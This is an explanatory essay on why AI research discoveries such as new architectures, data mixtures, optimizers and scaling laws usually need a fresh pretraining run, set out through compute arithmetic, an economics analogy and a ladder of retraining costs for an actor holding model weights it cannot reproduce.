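# AI research discoveries that can only be used through a new pretraining run

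## How a language model is made, and who can make one

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a stretch of writing or computer code, works out how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The program is fairly short. The model's quality depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The program multiplies and adds these numbers at every step. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

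Producing weights takes know-how, which we call the recipe. It covers the architecture (how the program arranges its multiplications), the training data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), many settings, and how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data.

A better fine-tuning method can be applied to an existing model the week someone finds it. A better architecture usually can't, because a model's weights only work in the architecture they were trained in. Using the new architecture normally requires training a new model from the beginning, which takes months and thousands of chips. This matters little to a large lab, which always has another training run coming, but it matters a good deal to someone who has a strong model and uses it for AI research but can't train a successor.

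### From random numbers to a working model

Training starts with pretraining. Engineers set the model's weights to random values and feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual token, calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those adjustments. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is a poor assistant.

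Researchers judge a base model by its average error in predicting text it has not seen. This error is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

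Developers often follow pretraining with continued pretraining, also called mid-training. The procedure is the same, but it starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, and the text is usually a narrower selection with a lot of code, mathematics or long documents. The remaining training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

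The stages need vastly different amounts of computing. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a breakdown for a small open model: about 235,000 hours of chip time for pretraining, 2,000 for training on long texts, 12,000 for mid-training and 4,000 for post-training. Mid-training used 64 chips for a week. The whole project cost about €500,000, and pretraining accounted for some 97% of the arithmetic. Pretraining's share is probably smaller for frontier models, since their makers put far more effort into reinforcement learning, but the labs mostly keep those proportions secret.

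### Counting the compute

The unit for all this is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the individual weights. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes through the model, each weight is used in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4.

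Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the figure *UberWeb* (2026) gives. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the weights act on any given token, and only those count in the calculation. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active at once, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Qwen3-8B. The rule ignores some of the work, such as part of the mechanism by which tokens influence one another, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that this omission was only about 2% of the total for one recent pretraining run.

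The same arithmetic applies to the later stages. Training Qwen3-8B on one trillion further tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, a thirty-sixth of the compute used to pretrain it. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model first has to generate the attempts it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter to generate each token, 2 more to check it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 to learn from it. Using the model takes only the first 2. So the compute that went into pretraining Qwen3-8B would be enough for the finished model to read or write about 108 trillion tokens, three times its training data, which means an actor can have ample compute to run a model but far too little to make one.

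Frontier runs are tens to hundreds of times larger than these examples. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took almost 10²⁷ calculations, according to The New York Times' *What are data centers doing?* (2026), cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, took about a fifty-millionth of that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken under 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them well under. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, with added compute explaining only part of it.

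By a crude estimate, such a run, at 10²⁷ FLOP, takes between three and a half and six months. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote in a post that Astra trained on upwards of 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips (quoted in 今泉, 2026, *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング*). A closely related chip can do at most 2,250 trillion operations a second at ordinary training precision, according to the Beam report, and Epoch AI finds that large runs typically get 30% to 50% of the theoretical maximum. At the 21% that Beam's developers managed, the run would take eight months. The 10²⁷ FLOP may include post-training, and some of the 100,000 chips may have worked on only part of the job.

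Training a frontier model takes on the order of months. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs much longer than nine months don't make economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later with better ones.

Improvements in algorithms are usually measured by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the new technique. Suppose a lab uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with its standard recipe, then switches to a new optimizer and gets a model with lower log-perplexity from the same compute. If the old recipe would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match that result, the optimizer's compute-equivalent gain is 3. The lab can use that gain to train a better model for the same money, or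 one as good as before for a third of the money.

The gain from a discovery can change with the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. A reported gain is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

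These gains accumulate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, in addition to the growth in compute itself.

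### Having the weights without the means to make more

Suppose an actor obtains, by whatever means, the weights of a model that can do AI research. The actor has enough hardware to run and fine-tune the model, but not to pretrain one of the same size. We call such an actor compute-poor.

The research ability already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure.

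A pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about three and a half years on 1,000 Blackwell-class chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, and a run the size of Astra's would take about 35 years. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips at the end of 2025.

The threshold for being "compute-poor" is less clear than those numbers suggest, and McCandlish's disclosure changed it. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a model near the frontier, then about 13,000 Blackwell-class chips, a large but not unimaginable number, could train one in 100 days. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish's statement covers most, but not all, of the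 year's Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more compute.

The cost of a single run probably also understates the cost of entry. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone could skip part of that spending with a complete and tested recipe, but not with discoveries that nobody has yet tried at full size.

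Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that anyone who holds a frontier model's weights has a working model, which they can immediately run, fine-tune and profit from without further research. They contrast this with holding an algorithmic insight, their term for a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems, whether during pretraining, after it or when the model is in use. They think some insights are worth more than any single model because an insight can improve successive generations of models. But a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. An actor without them could still sell it to someone better equipped, or use it to close some narrower gap.

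The weights also reveal part of the recipe that produced them, mostly the architecture. A weight file is a list of large tables of numbers, and the design determines their dimensions. Epoch AI works through the example of the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, represents each token as 1,024 numbers, and has inner layers 4,096 wide. Its weight file would contain a table of 30,000 by 1,024 and a repeating series that includes tables of 1,024 by 4,096. Somebody who opened the file could read all three figures from these dimensions and count the repeats to get the number of layers.

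*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, contains differing views on how hard it would be to work out a model's architecture from its weights. One participant points out that weight files often include helpful names for the tables, and that if the model used a standard formula between its layers, one could find it by trying the candidates in turn. Another is far less sure, and guesses that rebuilding a working program from a bare list of named tables could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contains. They mention that getting Google's Gemma model to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. These are guesses by forum users, and the upper figure is so large that it mostly reflects uncertainty,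 but they suggest that an architecture is easiest to recover from the weights when it resembles published designs.

The data and the training method are much harder to recover. Someone with the weights can count the parameters but can't directly read off the number of training tokens, let alone which texts they came from, in what order and proportions, or which optimizer and settings were used. Banerjee concludes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short note on the security of AI models, that weights show the architecture and not much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think weights show slightly more, and say that access to them can reveal some of the innovations used to make them.

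Banerjee allows one exception. If a company had trained its model on internal research documents, someone who held the model might be able to get the company's trade secrets by asking it. A commenter under the note doubts that today's frontier models were trained on such documents. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and the answer could change as labs build models specifically to help their own researchers.

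Banerjee also suspects that anyone who got the weights would have many of the algorithmic secrets too. Those secrets would be of limited help to an actor with little compute, who would still have to do a pretraining run to use even a complete pretraining recipe, whether they took it, bought it or worked it out.

The same problem applies to faster AI research, which Banerjee considers one of the better reasons to want an unreleased model. In the note's example, a model that makes AI research five times faster would let a lagging country speed up its own research by the same factor and make it far easier to leapfrog the leaders. That is plausible for a country with large data centres. An actor without them could make discoveries five times faster, but how much its AI improved would depend on how many of those discoveries it could apply to the model it already has.

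## Improvements stored in weights and improvements stored in recipes

To tell whether such an actor could apply a given discovery, we can ask what someone has to run again before it has any effect. We call this the re-run test. A better prompt requires no re-run, since it works the next time someone uses the model. A better fine-tuning method requires running the fine-tuning again. A better way of choosing the random numbers that pretraining starts from requires running all of pretraining again, because training on trillions of tokens has already changed those numbers in an existing model. Until someone trains a new model, this last improvement exists only in the recipe.

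Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on how fast AI could improve itself, makes a similar distinction. It compares a case in which developers apply software improvements instantly with one in which they have to keep retraining. It says the instant case suits better prompting, better tool use, quantization (storing the weights with less precision) and perhaps fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a less clear fit because it needs a training run, though a short one, so a yes-or-no version of the test is too crude.

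### Old machines and new ones

Economists met the same problem with factories. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed what became the standard way of measuring technical progress:

y = z F(k, l)

Here y is output, k is capital such as machines, l is labour, and z is the state of technology. When z rises, every machine produces more, however old it is. Solow (1960), in *Investment and Technical Progress*, criticised the assumption that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress". Under that assumption, all progress resembles time-and-motion study, which improves how work is organised around existing machines. Many innovations, perhaps most, have no effect until someone builds them into new equipment.

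Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, who quote this passage, write Solow's alternative as an equation for the stock of machines:

dk/dt = q i − δ k

The stock of machines grows with investment, i, and shrinks as machines wear out at the rate δ. Technology now enters through q, the quality of new machines per unit of investment, and q multiplies only i. A country that stops investing therefore gains nothing from a rise in q, however fast. Economists call this embodied progress, as opposed to disembodied progress, which also makes old machines more productive.

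An actor with little compute but a strong AI researcher has a q that rises quickly and an i close to zero. The better prompts it finds belong in z and help immediately, while the better architectures it finds belong in q and can't help until a new pretraining run uses them.

The comparison is loose in places. Weights fall behind newer models, but they don't wear out. Greenwood and Jovanovic point out that society pays once to invent a technology but pays again to implement it for each user, and they cite an estimate that implementation costs the United States about 20 times as much as research. But with a language model, the big implementation cost is the training run, and anyone with a copy of the weights benefits from that run without paying for it again. Having the copy doesn't make the next run any cheaper. Greenwood and Jovanovic add that most countries have grown by implementing what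 others invented. An actor with little compute would be in the reverse position, with plenty of inventions and little means of implementing them.

Solow's equation also has no term for upgrading an old machine with a new part. AI developers can sometimes make a similar upgrade by altering an existing model and training it further.

### RAND's three classes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by when they apply in a model's life. Pretraining and training-time insights include architectures, optimizers, scaling laws and ways of selecting data. Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback and methods that fine-tune a model with little compute by training a small add-on. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster or improve its answers.

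Roughly, the first class needs a new pretraining run and the other two don't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use cheap post-training and inference techniques to strengthen public base models. But there are exceptions in both directions. The training-time class includes ways of saving memory, such as discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, or storing the optimizer's records in 8-bit numbers. An actor could use either one right away to fine-tune a model it already has. The inference class includes mixture-of-experts routing, which chooses which of a model's weights will act on each token and can't be used on a model trained without separate experts.

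Some techniques appear in two classes. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and mixture-of-experts each appear under both training and inference. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, appears under both post-training and inference, although most scaffolding changes no weights. This means we can't use Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' classes to answer the re-run test. That isn't a fault in a report about security, and they decline to match protective measures to types of insight anyway.

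Their point that a recipe is only as useful as its holder's ability to carry it out usefully adds to the test, which covers compute but not data or engineers. A fine-tuning method that needs a million answers graded by surgeons would do well on the test but be useless to most people.

### A ladder of five steps

The amount of retraining varies so much that we use a five-step scale instead of two categories. The last column of the table gives rough costs for an actor who already has Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's small open model.

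| Step | What someone has to run | Example | Compute, as a share of the original pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing retrained | Only the model itself | A better prompt | None |
| 2. Light fine-tuning | A short stage of post-training | Training on 800,000 worked answers | About 1/5,000 |
| 3. Retrofit | Continued pretraining of an altered model | Replacing one component, then training on a trillion tokens | 1/36 |
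| 4. Small new pretraining run | Pretraining of a smaller model from random weights | A new architecture with a billion parameters and a trillion tokens | About 1/290 |
| 5. Frontier-size run | Pretraining of a full-size model from random weights | The same architecture at full size | All of it |

The figure for light fine-tuning assumes about 8,800 tokens per answer and one pass through the data. The other figures follow from the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token.

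The order reflects how much of the existing model survives, and cost doesn't rise steadily along it. In these examples the small new run is cheaper than the retrofit, but it produces a billion-parameter model, which is little use as a replacement for a much stronger one. The small model could still assist the stronger one, for instance through speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. This is faster than having the large model write everything, so a recipe that makes better small models could speed up a large model without retraining it.

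Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly on one step of the ladder. A short run belongs on step 2, but a frontier lab's run could require far more compute than a compute-poor actor has, even though it involves no new pretraining. Such an actor may therefore also be unable to get the full benefit of some post-training discoveries.

### Hard cases

A faster attention kernel looks like the easiest case. Attention is the part of a language model through which tokens influence one another, and a kernel is a low-level program that carries out such a calculation on a chip. The calculation is

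output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the tokens, d is the width of Q and K, and softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to 1. With N tokens there are N × N scores. A simple program writes all of them to the chip's main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, processes them in blocks that fit in a smaller, faster memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a two- to threefold speedup over a standard implementation. FlashAttention computes the same formula, so existing weights work unchanged.

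The outputs are the same apart from small rounding differences. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) adapted FlashAttention to Nvidia's B200 chip. Each of the chip's processors can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 of the exponentials that softmax needs. The new kernel approximates 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, which runs on other circuits. The polynomial's worst error is about 600 times the hardware's, but the kernel then rounds the results so coarsely that the two methods agree to within the last digit on 99% of inputs. The kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library.

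An AI system then improved on FlashAttention-4. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem for seven days without human intervention. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions, ending with a kernel up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The lead was at most 3.5% over a newer version of Nvidia's library, which had overtaken FlashAttention-4 on the kind of attention language models use. Anyone running a suitable model on B200 chips could use the new kernel immediately. The gain for a whole model would be smaller because attention is only part of the work, and Chen and colleagues timed only the processing of input text.

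So the kernel belongs on step 1, provided the hardware is recent enough. *Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that FlashAttention brings only modest gains on older hardware. In Solow's terms, the improvement is partly embodied in chips rather than weights.

We would put each version of quantization on its own step of the ladder, because the versions require different amounts of training. A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits, and cutting that to 4 makes it smaller and cheaper to run. As *D²Quant* (2026) explains, post-training quantization (which here means converting a finished model) needs no training, while quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the lower precision but requires substantial data and compute. *QUASAR* (2026) describes post-training quantization as increasingly brittle on newer models, because reasoning and agentic models work through long texts in which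 small errors can build up. In an experiment in *QATFactory* (2026), building quantization into reinforcement learning gave 2.7 percentage points more accuracy on reasoning benchmarks than quantizing afterwards. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) moves the adaptation into pretraining itself. An actor who can't pretrain still gets the main benefit of quantization, which is a cheaper model, but perhaps loses some quality.

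The step for a synthetic-data generator, a system that writes training text, depends on how much text the training needs and what kind of training it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list synthetic data under pretraining, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes using 800,000 generated samples purely for fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. That large gain came at step 2, but the same kind of generator would belong on step 5 if it produced trillions of tokens for a new base model.

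But the students in that experiment learned from a much stronger teacher, which an actor trying to improve the best model it has would lack. It could have the model generate many answers and train it on those that pass a check, but the DeepSeek result provides little evidence of how much that would improve the model.

A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is harder to classify. A model holds a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a new tokenizer splits text differently, many rows no longer correspond to any token, and the later layers, which learned to work with the old tokens, receive unfamiliar input. Replacing the table takes little work, but adapting the rest of the model to it takes much more, which makes the tokenizer a candidate for a retrofit. Without a retrofit, the new tokenizer has to wait for step 5.

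Some reinforcement-learning methods work only on better base models. The method itself runs on step 2, but it may fail because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. DeepSeek's developers first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% through reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%.

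*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical example of how this can happen. In the problem it constructs, a model always earns the reward if it keeps choosing the right subtask, but still earns it half the time if it keeps choosing the wrong one. A base model learns the right behaviour if it starts out choosing correctly often enough, and otherwise gets stuck in the wrong behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold in experiments. Below it, reinforcement learning only sharpened what the model already tended to do, while above it the model learned to take an action that its earlier training had discouraged. Those models had at most 85 million parameters and operated in an artificial world, so we can't infer from them where the threshold would be for frontier models.

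The same discovery can therefore be on step 2 for one actor and step 5 for another. This should favour an actor who holds a frontier model, since its base model is about as good as any. But that actor may have only the finished model, not the base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both its accuracy on a single try and its chance of getting at least one of 32 tries right. When the model was fine-tuned first, the single-try score still rose but the 32-try score fell. An actor starting from post-trained weights might therefore gain less from new methods, though the result comes from one training set-up.

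A scaling law is purely a recipe discovery. It predicts how log-perplexity will change with model size and the amount of data, which helps a developer decide how to allocate a given amount of compute. With Qwen3-8B's compute budget, a developer could have trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens or one with 80 billion parameters on 3.6 trillion. A scaling law predicts which model would be better. It can't improve a model that has already been trained, and an actor without a comparable budget can't choose between these options. It might help this actor with a small run on step 4. A law about how to divide compute between reinforcement learning and running the model would be more useful to this actor, who has some compute for both.

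### The argument to be tested

With these distinctions in place, we can state the case for thinking that a compute-poor actor would waste most of what its AI researchers discovered:

1. A recipe discovery helps only a model trained with it from the start.
2. Most of the value that automated researchers find is of this kind.
3. The actor cannot run, buy or borrow a large enough run while the discovery is still worth having.

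Therefore most of that value sits unused.

The first two premises are hard to support with the same definition of "recipe discovery". If the term covers everything that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify as pretraining, the second premise is easier to believe, but the first is false because that class includes memory-saving methods and synthetic data that work in fine-tuning. If the term covers only discoveries with no use below step 4, the first premise is true more or less by definition, but the second needs much stronger evidence. The argument has to use one meaning throughout. Retrofits matter most here because each one that works reduces the number of unused discoveries.

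The third premise depends on time as well as money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean how long an insight keeps its special value before something better replaces it or others find it independently. If an actor needs three years to assemble the chips for a run, everyone else may have improved on the recipe by then. An actor who can rent the chips for 100 days doesn't face that delay, nor does one who can sell the recipe to a lab, although the sale wouldn't improve the actor's own model.

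Even if all three premises hold, the actor could still make a lot of progress without a new pretraining run. Suppose automated researchers find improvements worth ten doublings of efficiency, and seven of them need a new frontier-size run. The conclusion is then true, because most of the gains are unusable without that run, but the other three doublings would still make the actor's existing model eight times as efficient.

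## Why new architectures, data mixtures, optimizers and scaling laws normally need a fresh run

This argument's first premise is that a discovery about the training recipe helps only a model trained with it from the start. The standard examples are new architectures, data mixtures, optimizers and scaling laws, and each needs a fresh run for a different reason. An actor who can't afford a fresh run can still get some benefit from each, though usually not much.

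### Architecture

An architecture determines how a model computes predictions from its weights. Training adjusts the weights to predict well under that architecture, so if the architecture changes, the same weights produce different predictions.

A recent design called attention residuals, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a good example. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer's input is the sum of the token's starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention residuals replace that sum with a weighted average, and the model learns the proportions. Raschka, in *attention residuals*, writes the two as follows:

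standard: h = v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …

attention residuals: h = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Here h is a layer's input, v₀ is the starting value, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the α's are learned proportions that add up to 1.

Suppose a toy model with two layers is trained to triple a number. Layer 1 multiplies the starting number by w₁. Layer 2 receives the starting number plus layer 1's output and multiplies that sum by w₂. The answer is the starting number plus both layers' outputs. Suppose training produces w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. For a starting number of 2, layer 1 outputs 1. Layer 2 receives 2 + 1 = 3 and outputs 3. The answer is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, which is correct.

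Suppose we keep those weights but replace each sum with an equal average. Layer 1 still outputs 1, but layer 2 now receives 1.5 and outputs 1.5. The answer is the average of 2, 1 and 1.5, which is 1.5 instead of 6. The new design can also triple numbers, but it needs different weights, such as w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4. With those weights, the old design gives 30. We can work out the right weights by hand in this toy example, but for a model with billions of weights, the only known way to find them is to train.

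A real transformer would avoid this error because it rescales each layer's input before using it. Dividing a sum by a constant makes no difference, so a finished model switched to equal averages would behave as before. But the benefit of attention residuals comes from unequal proportions, and the layers of a finished model were trained only on plain sums. Conversions of existing models often start from a setting like this one, which doesn't change the model's behavior, but they still need further training to get any benefit.

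*Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) shows how much a careless architecture change can harm a trained model. Moonshot's Kimi-Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, carries a running memory of the text in many channels, each of which fades at its own rate. The experimenters averaged neighbouring channels in groups of four to suit Google's chips, without retraining the model. Its perplexity on passages of about 8,000 tokens rose from 9.5 to 25.0. A perplexity of 25 means the model does as badly as if it were guessing among 25 equally likely tokens. A gentler change, which capped how slowly a channel could fade, lowered perplexity slightly, to 9.4.

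Averaging the channels raised Kimi-Linear's log-perplexity by about 0.97. Good new architectures lower it by far less. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) trained models from random weights at 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters, once with the standard design and once with a variant of attention residuals. The variant lowered the loss by about 0.06, 0.15 and 0.14, respectively. Based on a curve fitted to the standard models' training, these are compute-equivalent gains of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 times, and the variant used only 0.5% to 1.2% more arithmetic. Hyper-connections, a rival design, also beat the standard one at all three sizes, but by less.

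Those numbers measure arithmetic, not time. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) trained models of about half a billion parameters and found that plain attention residuals did slightly worse than the standard design, with a perplexity of 32.4 against 32.2. They also ran at 64% of the speed and used twice the memory. A modified version reached 31.5 but was almost as slow. Better engineering can reduce some of this overhead. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, explains that a simple implementation stores three sets of intermediate results where the standard design stores one, and that recomputing some of them removes the extra storage. Still, a 1.3-times gain in arithmetic does not make up for losing a third of the speed on the same chips.

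Without a new run, an actor can still use architectural changes that work with already trained weights, such as the cap on fading. These changes mostly make a model cheaper or easier to run. The actor can also build small models with the new design, or try to retrofit an existing model with it.

### Data mixture

A better data mixture doesn't change the program at all, so nothing breaks. The difficulty is that the model has already read the old one. Pretraining looks for weights, θ, that minimise an average error:

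L(θ) = p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + …

L₁ might be the error on web pages and L₂ the error on computer code, and the p's are their shares of the training text. The finished model does not store these shares. They affected it through a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the weights left by the previous one, so nobody can go back and replace some of the web pages with textbooks.

A data mixture can be adjusted after pretraining by training the model on more of whatever was underrepresented. Suppose 10% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3-8B were mathematics and science, and new research found that the share should have been 20%. Training on another 4.5 trillion tokens of only mathematics and science would raise the share to 20% for an eighth of the original compute, if that much good text exists. But the model would see all of this added text after most of its internal representations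 had formed, and experiments would be needed to show whether that works as well as using the right mixture throughout.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, come closest to answering it. At Nvidia, they pretrained four models of 8 billion parameters from random weights, each on a trillion tokens. One model saw only general text, which already included some mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens were reasoning data, meaning questions with worked answers in mathematics, science and code. One of these used a large and varied collection of 336 billion tokens, another used 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long answers, and the last used both. (The small collection must have recurred many times to fill a fifth of a trillion tokens, which may have held that model back.)

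Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same high-quality reasoning examples. On a set of hard tests, the three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 37.3%, 46.7% and 51.0%, while the model without it averaged 29.9%. They also gave that model twice as much fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up, but it reached 34.0%, still below the weakest of the other three.

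Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap either. Afterwards, the model without early reasoning data averaged 37.9%, and the one with both collections averaged 56.7%. The gap was much larger on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where they scored 12% and 45%, than on a test of graduate-level science, where they were only 3.5 points apart.

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't fully make up for a weak foundation. We think their experiment supports this for fine-tuning of roughly the size they tried. It is weaker evidence about continued pretraining, which matters most here. Three of the four models each saw about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data mixed with general text, but the researchers didn't give the fourth model the same 200 billion tokens at the end. They doubled its fine-tuning data instead, which is a much weaker remedy.

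Better methods of choosing a data mixture still require a new pretraining run. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) trained small models on various mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size, number of tokens and mixture, and solved for the best shares. It did this once for the lowest average loss over seven kinds of text, and again for the lowest loss on a kind of text that was not in the training data. Each goal had its own set of shares, so using them meant training two separate models of 7 billion parameters, each on 150 billion tokens.

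*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) deals with data sources too small to fill their share of the training mixture without repetition. Its formula estimates how often to repeat each source, for instance 35 times for one and 17 times for another. According to the paper, this can replace a grid of trial runs with one better run, although the result fell somewhat short of the best mixture. This saves a lot of compute, but only for those who can still do the remaining pretraining run.

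Discoveries about data are easier to apply to an existing model than discoveries about architecture, because training has later stages and each needs data. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned their three favoured models, the average score was 45.0% with the small high-quality collection and 31.5% with the large varied one. An actor with little compute could apply that finding within days. Many developers also save their best text for the end of pretraining. Moonshot trained its Moonlight model, described below, on 5.7 trillion tokens and used its highest-quality data, mostly mathematics, code and reasoning, for the last 0.5 trillion. A developer could apply a discovery about that last stage through continued pretraining, but a discovery about the first five trillion tokens would mostly require a new run.

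### Optimizer

For years nearly everyone used an optimizer called AdamW. After each batch of text, it starts from the gradient, which states for each weight how a small change would affect the error, and then does the following for each weight separately:

1. It keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients.
2. It keeps a second running average, of their squares.
3. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, and moves the weight against the result. A setting called the learning rate determines how far.
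4. It shrinks the weight slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay.

The division in step 3 means that weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move by similar amounts. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, proposed an alternative that works on a whole table of weights at once:

1. Muon keeps one running average of the table's gradients.
2. It splits this average into independent directions, each with a strength, and sets all the strengths to about 1.
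3. It moves the table against the result, again by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

A small example shows how AdamW and Muon differ. Suppose the gradient for a 2×2 weight matrix has been steady, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). AdamW divides each entry by its own typical size, so every entry of its step is 1. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient has a strength of 3 in the direction where the two inputs rise together, and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. AdamW's step has a strength of 2 in the first direction and 0 in the second, so the model learns nothing about the second. Muon's step has a strength of 1 in both directions.

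Splitting a large table into directions exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut. It scales the table down and puts it several times through a formula that acts on each strength x as

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

In our example, a single pass changes the scaled strengths from 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.75 and 0.94. They don't need to reach exactly 1.

Jordan and colleagues tested Muon on small models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) made it work on larger ones by adding weight decay, which kept some weights from growing too large in long runs, and by scaling each update to suit the shape of the weight matrix. They trained models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters with Muon and with AdamW. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9.

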